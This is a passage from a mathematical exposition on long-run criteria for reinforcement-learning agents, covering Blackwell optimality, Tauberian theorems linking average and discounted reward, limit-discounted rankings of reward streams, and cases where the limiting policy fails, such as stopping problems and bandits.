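2. For each state and each alternative action, compute how much the value would change if the agent took that action once and then returned to the current policy. This change is also a rational function of γ.
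3. Determine whether the change is positive or negative for γ just below one.
4. Switch to an action with a positive change and repeat. If there is none, stop.

The third step needs no decimal arithmetic. If we write γ as 1−x, the sign of a polynomial for very small positive x is the sign of its lowest-order nonzero coefficient. In the example with policies A, B and C, an agent following B would gain 10 − (5 + 5γ) = 5x by taking C's first action instead. The agent switches because this gain is positive for γ just below 1, although a calculation at γ = 1 alone would miss it.

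Each switch raises the value for all γ close enough to one, so no policy recurs. Since there are finitely many policies, the procedure stops. The final policy has no improving switch for any γ close enough to one, so it is Blackwell-optimal.

How long this takes depends on which improving action the method chooses. For processes without chance events, Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan prove that the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, however large or finely specified the rewards are. For general processes with n states, their bound on the expected number of operations grows roughly like e raised to a multiple of √(n log n), which is slower than exponential but faster than any polynomial. Grand-Clément and Petrik's approach has a polynomial bound for general processes, but that bound also increases with the number of digits in the data,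 so neither result makes the other redundant. The symbolic method has the practical advantage of never having to represent a number like 1 − 10⁻⁶⁶.

### Learning the policy from samples

All of these methods assume exact knowledge of the rewards and probabilities. Boone and Tuynman (2026), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, ask what an agent can learn by acting in an unknown process and observing the results. They consider only *communicating* processes, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps like those a universal agent can face.

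Small errors matter because Blackwell optimality depends on exact ties. In the main example, the agent can stay in state 1 for an average reward of 2 per step, or stay in state 2 for an average of 2 + θ. Moving from state 2 to state 1 gives a one-time reward of 3, and moving the other way gives 0. The agent knows everything except θ, which it has to estimate from noisy rewards.

The Blackwell-optimal policy is to go to state 2 and stay there if θ is positive, however small, and to go to state 1 and stay there if θ is zero or negative. When θ is zero, both policies have a gain of 2, but going to state 1 has the higher bias from both states: 0 rather than −2 from state 1, and 1 rather than 0 from state 2.

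The Blackwell discount factor behaves just as badly. For positive θ it is 2/(2+θ), which is 0.995 for θ = 0.01 and 0.9995 for θ = 0.001. It approaches one as θ shrinks to zero, but at θ = 0 going to state 1 is the best policy for every γ. An agent that can't rule out arbitrarily small positive values of θ therefore can't choose a γ that is certain to be high enough.

Treating the estimates as exact doesn't work either. If θ is zero, its estimate will be slightly positive about half the time, no matter how much data the agent has, and the agent will then prefer the wrong policy. Boone and Tuynman solve this with an algorithm that treats near-ties as ties. After t steps, it ignores differences smaller than about t^(−1/4) and compares the policies at the next level of Veinott's hierarchy. The errors in its estimates shrink faster, roughly as t^(−1/2). After 10,000 steps the tolerance is 0.1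 and a typical error is around 0.01, and after 100 million steps they are 0.01 and 0.0001. The algorithm therefore keeps treating true ties as ties but eventually detects any real difference. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero, for Blackwell optimality and for every level below it.

The convergence can be very slow. If θ = 0.001, the tolerance does not fall below θ until a trillion steps have passed.

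The agent also can't always tell when it has found the right policy. Suppose it wants to stop and announce a policy that is correct with probability at least 99%. If θ is zero, any finite set of observations would be almost as likely if θ were slightly positive or slightly negative. These two cases have different optimal policies, so whatever the agent announces would be wrong in one of them. Boone and Tuynman prove that an agent can stop with such a guarantee exactly when the process has only one *Bellman-optimal* policy.

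A policy is Bellman-optimal if deviating from it for one action cannot raise the gain, and cannot raise the immediate reward plus the expected bias afterwards while leaving the gain unchanged. This condition is stricter than having the highest gain but weaker than having the highest bias. When θ is zero, the policy of going to state 2, even from state 1, satisfies it. Staying in state 1 for one more step earns 2 and only postpones the penalty for moving, so the agent is no better off relative to the average of 2 per step. The policy of going to state 1 is also Bellman-optimal, so there are two such policies and the agent can never stop.

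The condition is the same at every level of the hierarchy, including the lowest. When θ is zero, both policies have the highest average reward, but an agent that wanted only that still couldn't certify either one, because a tiny change in θ would make that policy suboptimal. Boone and Tuynman prove in general that if a process has several Bellman-optimal policies, then for each of at least two of them, an arbitrarily small change to the process can make it the only policy with the highest average reward.

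When only one policy is Bellman-optimal, it is also the only Blackwell-optimal policy, and it stays optimal under small enough changes to the process. The agent can then calculate how large its estimation error can be while its policy remains optimal, and stop once its estimates are more accurate than that.

The impossibility result concerns exact optimality. If θ lies between −0.001 and 0.001, an agent that always goes to state 1 loses at most 0.001 in average reward per step, whatever the sign of θ. Boone and Tuynman suggest that an agent may therefore still be able to learn a nearly optimal policy when it cannot certify an optimal one.

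## When the limit does not exist, and how policies can still be ranked

In a finite decision process, the discounted values of two policies cross only finitely often, so their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to one. This argument requires a fixed, finite number of states. If the state has to include the number of steps taken, there are infinitely many states, and the ranking of two policies can keep changing as γ approaches one.

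### Rewards in ever longer runs

Hutter gives an example of a reward stream without an average reward. It alternates runs of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the one before: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. About ⅔ of the rewards so far are ones at the end of a long run of ones, but only about ⅓ are at the end of a long run of zeros, so the mean keeps moving between these two values and never converges.

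The normalised discounted value, counted from the first step, hardly moves. It is

V(γ) = 1 − γ + γ³ − γ⁷ + γ¹⁵ − …

and as γ approaches one it swings by only about 0.003 on either side of ½ (more precisely, by 0.00275). It is about 0.5028 at γ = 0.99875 and about 0.4976 at γ = 0.99937. Discounting smooths the swings because V is itself a weighted mean of averages. If Uₘ is the mean of the first m rewards, then

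V(γ) = (1−γ)² · (U₁ + 2γU₂ + 3γ²U₃ + …).

For γ = 0.99, about 82% of the weight falls on averages over 51 to 400 steps. The runs double in length three times in that range, so the high and low averages largely cancel.

They never cancel completely, though. Let S(γ) = γV(γ) = γ − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁸ + …. The terms after the first are the same series in γ² with the signs reversed, so S(γ) = γ − S(γ²). If S had a limit L as γ approaches one, then L = 1 − L, so L would be ½. But applying the equation twice gives S(γ) = γ − γ² + S(γ⁴), which is greater than S(γ⁴). At γ = 0.995, S is 0.5009, so it is higher at the fourth root of 0.995, higher again at the sixteenth root, and so on. These discount factors approach one while S moves away from ½, so there is no limit.

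Faster-growing runs make the discounted value swing as widely as possible. Let the reward change at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (the numbers 2^(2^n)), each the square of the one before. The rewards are 0 up to step 3, 1 from step 4 to 15, 0 from step 16 to 255, and so on. If a run starts at step T and ends just before T², and 1/(1−γ) is T^1.5, nearly all the discount weight falls inside that run. The steps before T have about 1/√T of the weight, and the steps from T² on have almost none.

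| 1/(1−γ) | Run with most of the weight | Value of the stream | Better than a constant ½? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | ones, from step 256 | 0.943 | yes |
| about 16.8 million | zeros, from step 65,536 | 0.004 | no |
| about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | ones, from step 2³² | 0.99998 | yes |

If an agent must make a single, irreversible choice between this stream and a reward of ½ at every step, its preference changes with every row of the table. Because the rows continue without end as γ approaches one, no policy is optimal, or even nearly optimal, for all γ close to one. Choosing the stream loses almost ½ at every other row, and choosing the constant reward loses almost ½ at the rows in between. Tossing a fair coin reduces the worst loss only to about ¼. A rule that picks an action that is optimal again and again as γ rises does not help either, because both actions meet that condition.

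Hutter warned that limits of value may not exist beyond ergodic processes. By Blackwell's theorem, they exist in finite processes even without ergodicity, but a universal agent's mixture is not limited to finite processes. A very short program can produce this stream by counting steps and, whenever the count reaches the current boundary, squaring the boundary and switching the reward. The environment therefore starts with a positive probability, and the agent can't rule it out without evidence against it. Suppose the agent's early observations describe the rule, so that it assigns this environment more than ⅔ of its belief when it chooses. The other environments can then shift the comparison by less than ⅓, while this one shifts it by more than ⅓ in alternating directions. The agent's preference therefore keeps flipping whatever the rest of the mixture contains.

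### The Tauberian theorem for a single stream

In both examples, the average and the discounted value fail to converge together. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that this always happens with bounded rewards. In the form given by Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2010), in *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*, the theorem has two parts. First,

lim inf Uₘ ≤ lim inf V(γ) ≤ lim sup V(γ) ≤ lim sup Uₘ,

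where m grows without bound and γ approaches one. The lower limit, lim inf, is the lowest level to which a quantity keeps returning, and the upper limit, lim sup, is the highest. Second, if the two middle terms are equal, all four are equal. So the average reward exists exactly when the normalised discounted value has a limit, and the two are then the same number. (Hutter's theorem of 2006 is different, because it fixes the schedule of weights and lets the agent's age grow.)

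The chain of inequalities follows from the formula for V as a weighted mean of averages. As γ approaches one, the weight on any fixed number of early averages tends to zero, so V cannot stay outside the range of the later averages.

The second part is harder because it recovers the behaviour of the averages from a smoothed version of them. Mathematicians call such results Tauberian, after Alfred Tauber. They always need an extra condition, here that the rewards are bounded. With the unbounded rewards 1, −2, 3, −4, …, the normalised discounted value is (1−γ)/(1+γ)², which tends to 0, while the averages keep alternating between values near ½ and −½.

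Jovan Karamata later found a short proof. Suppose V(γ) tends to α. The same is true if we replace γ by γ², γ³ or any other fixed power, since these also approach one. Dividing by the power j+1 gives

(1−γ) · Σ γ^t · (γ^t)^j · rₜ → α/(j+1),

and 1/(j+1) is the integral of x^j from 0 to 1. By adding such terms, we can replace (γ^t)^j by any polynomial P(γ^t), and the limit is then α times the integral of P. The plain average over m steps has the same form, with γ = e^(−1/m) and, in place of P, the function that equals 1/x for x above 1/e and 0 below. This function is not a polynomial, but polynomials can come as close to it as we like in total area. Because the rewards are bounded, a small area between the two functions means a small difference between the two sums. The integral of 1/x from 1/e to 1 is 1, so the average tends to α.

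### When the agent chooses the stream

The theorem covers one stream at a time, so it applies to any fixed policy in a deterministic environment, but not to the best achievable value, because the best policy can change with m or γ. Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin showed how much difference this makes.

*Asymptotic properties of optimal trajectories in dynamic programming* (2010) gives an example in which an agent can wait for as many steps as it likes, at a reward of 0. If it stops after n steps, it receives 1 at each of the next n steps and then 0 forever. Over a lifetime of 2n steps, the best plan is to wait for the first n steps and collect 1 at each of the remaining n. The average reward is ½, and no plan does better, since the agent can't collect more ones than the number of steps it has waited.

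With exponential discounting, waiting n steps has the normalised value

γ^n − γ^(2n).

The value of waiting n steps is x − x², where x = γ^n. It reaches its maximum of ¼ at x = ½, so the agent should wait for exactly one effective horizon, or about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. Apart from rounding, the best value is ¼ for every γ close to one, so both limits exist but differ.

Two other long-run criteria give two further answers. Any single policy has an average reward of 0, because it collects at most a finite number of ones. An agent that gives weight 1/n to each step from n+1 to 2n, and no weight to the others, should wait n steps, and it values the result at 1.

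| How the agent evaluates the future | Best plan | Value in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average over m steps, m growing | wait m/2 steps | ½ |
| Exponential discounting, γ approaching one | wait one effective horizon | ¼ |
| Equal weights on steps n+1 to 2n, n growing | wait n steps | 1 |
| Average reward of one fixed policy | any | 0 |

The finite-horizon agent does better than the discounter because it knows when the end will come and can time its ones to arrive just before it. Under the survival interpretation, the discounter doesn't know when it will die, so it has to use the same waiting time for every possible lifetime.

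Oliu-Barton and Vigeral describe a physical version in which a vehicle starts at rest and can accelerate but never brake. In terms of rewards instead of their costs, it earns 1 per unit of time while its position is between 1 and 2. Because its speed never falls, it spends no longer in this stretch than it took to get there. The limits are again ½ and ¼. Oliu-Barton and Vigeral also give a version with a smooth payoff and a bounded set of positions and speeds, so the gap doesn't depend on a sudden jump in reward or an unbounded space.

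The gap can arise only if convergence is uneven across states. In *A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (1992), Lehrer and Sorin proved that the best finite-horizon averages converge uniformly if and only if the best normalised discounted values do, and that the limits are then the same. Uniform convergence means that for any tolerance, one horizon is long enough for all starting states. No such horizon exists in the waiting example. An agent that has just stopped after waiting n steps receives a reward of 1 on each of the next n steps and 0 after that. Its long-run average is therefore 0, but its average over the next n steps is 1, and n can be as large as we like.

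The proof, which Oliu Barton and Vigeral adapt to continuous time, shows the role of uniformity. Let v be the limit of the best averages from the starting state. Discounted reward is a mixture of averages over different horizons, so if every long average is at most slightly above v, the discounted value cannot be much above v either. It remains to find one plan that does well under discounting, which means doing well over many horizons at once.

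Suppose an agent follows a plan that is best for a long lifetime t. At an intermediate time s, it is in a state it could have reached from the start, and the steps it took to get there hardly matter in the long run, so its limit from that state is at most v. If convergence is uniform, its average over the remaining t − s steps is therefore at most slightly above v, provided that many steps remain. Since the average over all t steps is close to v, the average over the first s steps can't be far below v. The plan is thus good for every lifetime between a small fraction of t and nearly all of t. A discount factor with 1/(1−γ) in the middle of this range puts almost all of its weight on those lifetimes.

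In the waiting example, this argument fails at its second step. Halfway through its plan, the agent has earned nothing, and the rest of the plan averages 1, above the limit of ½.

Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, extends the result from these two families of weights to arbitrary weights that add up to 1. He measures impatience by the sum of the changes in weight from each step to the next, which is 1/n for an average over n steps and 1−γ for exponential discounting. As impatience tends to zero, the best values may not converge uniformly, but if they do, the limit is the same function of the starting state whichever weights are used. For deterministic problems with finitely many states, they always converge. So where convergence is uniform for every such family, a designer who wants only the limiting value doesn't have to choose between exponential weights,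 power weights and long averages. Making every weight small doesn't guarantee the same limit. With the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, equal weights on many odd steps give the value 1, and equal weights on many even steps give 0. These weights rise and fall at every step, so their impatience does not tend to zero.

Other work extends the theorem to settings where the agent has an opponent. Khlopin (2016) proves it for two-player zero-sum games in *Tauberian theorem for value functions*. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies a related theorem to *robust* decision processes, in which the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and judges each policy by the worst of them.

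Even when the values converge, the best policy can keep changing as γ approaches one. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives a robust process with two actions in which the better action switches infinitely often as γ approaches one, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists, even among policies that remember the whole history. But both actions have the best average reward, so the normalised loss from choosing either one tends to zero. An agent in this process therefore loses little by ignoring the switching, unlike an agent offered the stream with squared boundaries.

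### Finite processes with hidden states

A universal agent doesn't observe the state of its environment, so the most relevant positive result is about partial observation. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, considers processes with finitely many states, actions and signals, in which the agent knows the rules but sees only the signals. The paper proves that the best average reward, as the lifetime grows, and the best normalised discounted value, as γ approaches one, converge to the same limit. It also proves that for every ε > 0, a single policy is within ε of the best value for every γ close enough to one and every sufficiently long lifetime.

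The agent's belief, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, summarizes its situation at any time. Blackwell's own proof doesn't apply because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. But if two beliefs are close, any policy yields nearly the same reward from both, so a finite number of beliefs can approximate all the others. This makes the convergence uniform, so Lehrer and Sorin's theorem applies.

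We can't strengthen "within ε" to "optimal". In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a machine starts in a bad state, and the agent never observes the machine's state. The action *repair* earns nothing, moves a bad machine to the good state with probability ½, and leaves a good machine good. The action *run* earns 1 if the machine is good and 0 if it is bad, and leaves the state unchanged.

An agent that repairs ten times and then runs the machine forever has an average reward of 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999. With more repairs it can come as close to 1 as it likes, so the limiting value is 1. But no policy is optimal for all γ close to one:

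- If the agent eventually only runs the machine, a small chance remains that it is earning nothing, and one more repair would have been worth its cost for a high enough γ.
- If it eventually only repairs, it earns nothing from then on.
- Otherwise, it at some point runs the machine and then repairs it. If the machine is bad with probability y, swapping these two actions delays the reward by one step but raises it from 1 − y to 1 − y/2, which is an improvement for γ close to one.

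An agent can still do well by repairing less and less often, for example only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By step 10,000 it has made 100 repairs, which took 1% of its time. Its average reward tends to 1, so this policy is within ε of optimal for every ε, although it is never exactly optimal.

The theorem covers an agent that is uncertain which of several finite processes it is in, because we can treat the identity of the process as part of the hidden state. The limit also exists for an infinite list of finite processes. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so all but finitely many of them have a total probability as small as we like, and together these can change any policy's normalised value by no more than that total. In a universal mixture, the limit can fail to exist because some environments have unbounded memory, like the one that squares its boundaries, not because there are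 infinitely many environments.

### Ranking streams without giving them a value

To choose between two policies, an agent only has to know which is better, and this can be clear even if neither has a limiting value. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, define a ranking that uses only differences. A stream u is at least as good as a stream v if

lim inf Σ γ^(t−1) (uₜ − vₜ) ≥ 0 as γ approaches one.

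They developed this *limit-discounted* ranking to compare the welfare of successive generations, where Ramsey's objection to discounting is strongest. When the ranking is applied to two policies, uₜ and vₜ are their expected rewards at step t. The sum is not normalised, so a single extra reward of 1 still makes a difference of 1 in the limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying the sum by 1−γ would reduce that difference to 0 in the limit, as average reward does.

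The reward streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … both average ½. The first stream's discounted total exceeds the second's by 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1+γ), which tends to ½ as γ → 1. The first stream is therefore better, because receiving every 1 a step sooner is worth half a unit of reward in the limit.

More generally, suppose an agent can have a stream u now, or receive a payment c now and the stream u one step later. The discounted difference between these options is

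(u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …) − c − γ(u₁ + γu₂ + …) = V(γ) − c,

where V is the normalised discounted value of u. So the payment that exactly compensates for a delay of one step is the average reward of the stream, if it has one. Jonsson and Voorneveld call this the Compensation Principle, and it is one of three axioms from which they derive the ranking:

- *Strong Pareto*: a stream that is at least as high at every step, and higher at some step, is strictly better.
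- *Additivity*: adding the same stream to both options does not change their ranking.
- *Compensation Principle*: if u has the average ū, then u is exactly as good as ū followed by u.

Any ranking that satisfies these axioms agrees with the limit-discounted one whenever the difference between the two streams, u and v, has a finite sum or eventually repeats. For the main step of the proof, let sₙ be the total by which u is ahead of v after n steps, and suppose that these totals are bounded and have an average s̄. The difference u − v equals the stream s minus the same stream delayed by one step, (0, s). By Additivity, u is at least as good as v exactly when s is at least as good as (0, s). By the Compensation Principle, s is as good as (s̄, s). By Strong Pareto, (s̄, s) is at least as good as (0, s) exactly when s̄ is at least zero. Therefore u is at least as good as v exactly when its average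 lead s̄ is at least zero.

The Compensation Principle is the least obvious of the three, but simple cases of it follow from more familiar conditions. Suppose u is the reward sequence a, b, a, b, … and the agent is indifferent between u and (c, u). By Koopmans' stationarity axiom, putting another c in front of both options doesn't change the ranking, so (c, c, u) is as good as (c, u), and hence as good as u. These two sequences differ only in their first two rewards, which are c, c in (c, c, u) and a, b in u. If all steps count equally, c must be the average, (a+b)/2.

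The limit-discounted ranking also treats all times alike, so swapping the rewards of any two steps leaves a stream just as good. Like exponential discounting, it is stationary and time-consistent because the passage of time only rescales the difference between two options.

### Overtaking

Economists more often compare endless streams by their undiscounted running totals. Under the *overtaking* criterion, u is at least as good as v if u's total is never below v's from some date onwards. The *catching-up* criterion is slightly weaker and requires only that any shortfall shrink to zero.

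The table applies these rules to five pairs of streams. In each pair, the second stream is the first delayed by one step, with a payment inserted at the start.

| Stream | Payment with the delayed stream | Overtaking | Catching-up | Limit-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0 | original | original | original |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.4 | no ranking | no ranking | original |
| ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 0 | original | equal | equal |
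| 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise 0 | 0 | original | original | equal |
| 0 from each k! to 2k! − 1, otherwise 1 | 0.9 | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |

In the second row, the original stream is ahead by 0.6 after every odd step and behind by 0.4 after every even step. Overtaking can't rank the pair, because neither stream stays ahead. The limit-discounted ranking puts the original first, because its average lead is 0.1.

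In the third row, the two streams have the same total, but overtaking favours the one that approaches it sooner, even though its lead shrinks to zero. In the fourth, the original stream leads by 1 at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the totals are equal at all other steps. The limit-discounted ranking treats this as a tie because the lead is so rare that it averages zero. This may seem wrong, since the original stream is never behind and is sometimes ahead. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that if either older criterion ranks u at least as high as v, then so does theirs. Their criterion can therefore turn a strict preference into a tie, but it never reverses one or fails to rank a pair that an older criterion ranks.

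The last row is their example of a pair that their ranking can't compare. The zeros fill step 1, steps 2 to 3, 6 to 11, 24 to 47, and so on. Each run of zeros is as long as all the time before it, to within a step, but the runs of ones between them grow much longer. When a run of zeros lies about one effective horizon away, it takes up a quarter of the discount weight, by the same calculation as in Lehrer and Sorin's example. V(γ) therefore keeps swinging between ¾ and 1 as γ approaches 1. A payment c below ¾ is too small to compensate for the delay, and one above 1 is more than enough, but for a payment of 0.9 the sign of V(γ) − c keeps changing.

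The limit-discounted ranking has the same kind of gap for the streams at the start of this section. For the doubling runs, it fails only for constant payments within about 0.003 of ½. For the runs with squared boundaries, it fails for every constant payment between 0 and 1. The ranking can't compare either stream with a constant ½, so it doesn't help an agent that has to choose between the two.

An agent whose ranking has gaps must still choose, and it can lose reward by choosing carelessly. Let a be the stream in the last row of the table, and suppose the agent holds (0.9, a), meaning a reward of 0.9 followed by a. It can't rank this against a alone, so it might swap it for a. It can't rank a against (0.8, a) either, so it might then swap a for (0.8, a), which is exactly 0.1 worse than what it started with. The agent can avoid this by refusing any swap that would leave it worse off than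 with something it has already given up, but the ranking doesn't supply that rule.

### Why an explicit ranking must have gaps

No explicit rule that satisfies Strong Pareto and treats all times alike can rank every pair of reward sequences, even if every reward is 0 or 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld report that Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with these properties exist, but that William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that any such proof must use the axiom of choice. This axiom allows infinitely many choices to be made at once without a rule for making them, so a proof that uses it can show that a ranking exists without describing one.

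Lauwers's argument is about infinite lists of dates, and a version of it needs no advanced mathematics until the last step. Take any list n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … and let two streams take turns. The *odd* stream pays 1 from n₁ until just before n₂, from n₃ until just before n₄, and so on. The *even* stream pays 1 from n₂ until just before n₃, from n₄ until just before n₅, and so on. Otherwise both pay 0. Suppose a rule ranks every pair of streams, and call a list odd-favouring if the rule ranks its odd stream strictly higher. One can then always reverse this verdict by deleting some of the dates:

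- If the list is not odd-favouring, delete n₁. The new odd stream is the old even stream. The new even stream is the old odd stream without its first run of ones, so by Strong Pareto it is strictly worse than the old odd stream, which was no better than the old even stream. The new list is odd-favouring.
- If the list is odd-favouring, delete n₁ and also an even number of consecutive dates starting with n₄. The new even stream again lacks the first run of the old odd stream, but it now pays 1 without interruption from n₃ until the first date that remains after it. If we delete enough dates, it gains at least as many ones as it lost. Because all times count equally, the new even stream is at least as good as the old odd stream. The new odd stream only loses ones compared with the old even stream. The new list is not odd-favouring.

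So every infinite list contains another infinite list with the opposite verdict. But Fred Galvin and Karel Prikry proved that if a property can be built up, in countably many steps, from conditions on finitely many dates, then some infinite list has the same verdict as every infinite list it contains. Rules defined by sums, averages and limits, like all the rules in this section, give properties that can be built up this way, so each must leave some pair of streams unranked or violate one of the two conditions.

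Exponential discounting with a fixed γ ranks every pair of reward streams and satisfies Strong Pareto, but it gives earlier rewards more weight. Ranking streams by the lower limit of their averages also compares every pair, and it treats all times alike, but it violates Strong Pareto because changing any finite number of rewards doesn't affect that limit. The limit-discounted ranking satisfies Strong Pareto and treats all times alike, but it leaves some pairs unranked. A complete ranking that used the axiom of choice to satisfy both conditions would be of no use to an agent, since no one could write it down. Jonsson and Voorneveld also cite a result by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra that such a ranking can't be represented by assigning each stream a number, so no agent could follow it by maximising a value.

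### What the axioms select in finite processes

The gaps matter only if the agent can produce the streams involved. In a finite decision process whose state the agent observes, any stationary policy produces expected rewards that approach a repeating pattern exponentially fast. The limit-discounted ranking can compare every pair of such streams.

Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, uses this fact to ask which criteria an agent that doesn't discount could reasonably adopt. He calls average reward unselective and overtaking overselective. Suppose an agent chooses once between the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the rewards c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, in a process with only three states. Under average reward, both choices are optimal however large c is. Under overtaking, neither choice is optimal when 0 < c < 2. Under the limit-discounted ranking, the first choice is optimal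 when c ≤ 1 and the second when c ≥ 1.

Jonsson then assumes only that a ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, equal treatment of all times, Additivity, stationarity and a fifth condition linking infinite streams to long finite ones. Under this fifth condition, u must be at least as good as v if u is strictly better whenever both are cut off at a sufficiently late date. Overtaking satisfies all five conditions, so they do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. But he proves that any stationary policy that is optimal among stationary policies under such a ranking is also optimal under the limit-discounted ranking. If the ranking is also complete and continuous on the streams that stationary policies produce, it must agree with the limit-discounted ranking on all of those streams. The axioms of Jonsson and Voorneveld lead to the same result.

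These results go beyond the earlier axioms because they cover policies and processes with chance events. They also show that, in a finite process, an undiscounted agent that accepts the conditions and wants an optimal policy to exist has no real alternative to the limit-discounted ranking.

Jonsson obtains from them a criterion slightly weaker than Blackwell optimality. It requires the highest gain and then the highest bias, which is level 0 of Veinott's hierarchy. In the earlier example with three policies, only policy C (10, 0, 0, …) was Blackwell-optimal, but an agent must prefer early rewards to rank C above policy B (5, 5, 0, 0, …). An agent that treats all times alike is indifferent between 5, 0, 0, … and 0, 5, 0, …, and by Additivity it remains indifferent when 5 is added to the first step of both, which gives C and B.

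## When the limiting policy is not optimal

In the previous section, a preference between two policies could keep changing as γ approached one. Even when the best values converge and the agent's choice at every history settles, the policy that combines those choices can be worthless. The delay environment from earlier is the simplest case. The agent can stop once, at any step k, for a single reward of k/(k+1), and it gets nothing if it never stops.

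### Stopping later and later

An agent with a lifetime of m steps waits until step m, because the reward never stops rising, and receives m/(m+1). An exponential discounter prefers to wait at step k whenever γ is above 1 − 1/(k+1)², so it stops at the first k for which

k + 1 ≥ 1/√(1−γ).

| γ | Effective horizon | Step at which the agent stops | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 9 | 0.83 |
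| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 99 | 0.98 |
| 0.999999 | 693,147 | 999 | 0.998 |

The values are plain discounted sums, counted from step 1. They tend to 1, and no policy can do better than that.

At any given step k, the agent waits whenever γ exceeds 1 − 1/(k+1)². The limiting policy as γ → 1 therefore waits at every step, so it never stops and earns 0. Letting the lifetime m grow leads to the same policy. Hutter uses a nearly identical example and summarizes it as "immortal agents are lazy".

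An agent with moving lookahead also waits forever here, but because it keeps revising its plan. The discounters in the table never revise their plans, and all of them stop. The limiting policy takes its action at step 9 from agents with γ above 0.99 and its action at step 99 from agents with γ above 0.9999, and no single discounter would follow the resulting policy at every step.

### A reward that continues after stopping

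Average reward can't distinguish between policies in this environment, because a single reward has an average of 0. We can change this by giving an agent that stops at step k a reward of k/(k+1) at that step and every later one. The normalised discounted value of stopping at step k is then γ^(k−1)·k/(k+1), the same as for the single reward, so the table still applies. With a lifetime of m steps, the total reward is (m−k+1)·k/(k+1), which is highest when k+1 is close to √(m+2). The best policy for a lifetime of 98 steps stops at step 9 and averages 0.83. For 9,998 steps, it stops at step 99 and averages 0.98. The best average tends to 1 as the lifetime grows, but the limiting policy waits forever and averages 0.

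The best discounted values converge uniformly, as Lehrer and Sorin's theorem requires. An agent that hasn't stopped yet can get within 2√(1−γ) of the limit from any step, and after it stops its value is the same for every γ. The theorem therefore implies that the best averages and the best discounted values have the same limit, but it does not cover the limiting policy.

Hutter mentions higher-order terms of the discounted value, such as the bias, as a possible way to repair a bad limit. These terms can break a tie between policies that share the highest gain, but here no policy has the highest gain, because stopping one step later always gives a higher gain.

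Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, discuss a similar process from Martin Puterman's textbook in which the agent can start moving again after stopping. In state i it can stay for a reward of 1 − 1/i or move to state i+1 for a reward of 0. The limiting policy always moves and earns nothing, while a stationary policy that settles in state i averages 1 − 1/i. But an agent that counts its steps can stay i times in each state i before moving on, so its rewards begin 0, 0, ½, ½, 0, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 0. By the time it leaves state 100, its average is 99/103, or about 0.96, and the average tends to 1. This process therefore has an optimal policy that differs from the limiting policy, whereas no policy is optimal if stopping is final.

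### An arm that is always worth another pull

The same failure can occur when the agent has to learn. Suppose one arm of a slot machine always pays 0.9, and another pays 1 with an unknown probability θ and otherwise nothing. The agent starts with a uniform belief, under which all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that θ is above 0.9, and in that case it is 0.95 on average. A very patient agent can afford to find out, so as γ approaches one the best normalised value tends to

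0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905.

After any finite number of pulls, the agent still gives some probability to values of θ above 0.9. Let δ be the agent's current expectation of max(θ − 0.9, 0), which starts at 0.005 and never reaches zero. The agent can pull the unknown arm L more times and then settle on whichever arm looks better. For large L, this plan is worth about γ^L(0.9 + δ), which is more than 0.9 once γ is close enough to one.

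As in the earlier bandit example, once an agent prefers the known arm, it will pull it forever. Berry and Fristedt (1979) prove this in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* for a class of weights that includes exponential weights and known lifetimes. Choosing the known arm is therefore worth only 0.9, and the limiting choice at every finite history is the unknown arm, so the limiting policy never returns to the known arm. Its average reward is θ, which is 0.5 in expectation, while an agent that never experimented would get 0.9.

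Every actual discounter gives up on a bad arm eventually. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next pull succeeds is 1/(n+2), so the pull costs (1−γ)(0.9 − 1/(n+2)) in normalised value. Even if it revealed θ exactly, it would gain at most γδ, and δ has by then fallen to 0.1^(n+2)/(n+2). Comparing the two gives limits on the agent's persistence:

- With γ = 0.98, it never tries the unknown arm.
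- With γ = 0.9999, it quits after at most two failures at the start. Five successes and five failures are also enough to make it quit.
- With γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, it quits after at most six failures at the start.

The amount of evidence the agent needs before it quits grows without bound as γ approaches one, so the limiting policy never quits.

*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) explains this persistence for arms with normally distributed rewards. The *Gittins index* of an arm is the highest charge per pull at which the arm is still worth playing, and an optimal discounter always pulls the arm with the highest index. Russo proves that the index equals the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the arm's mean reward, apart from an error that vanishes as γ approaches one. For a belief with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, this quantile is 0.73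 at γ = 0.99, 0.87 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.98 at γ = 0.999999. The index of a known arm is its reward, so whatever that reward is, a sufficiently patient agent prefers the uncertain arm.

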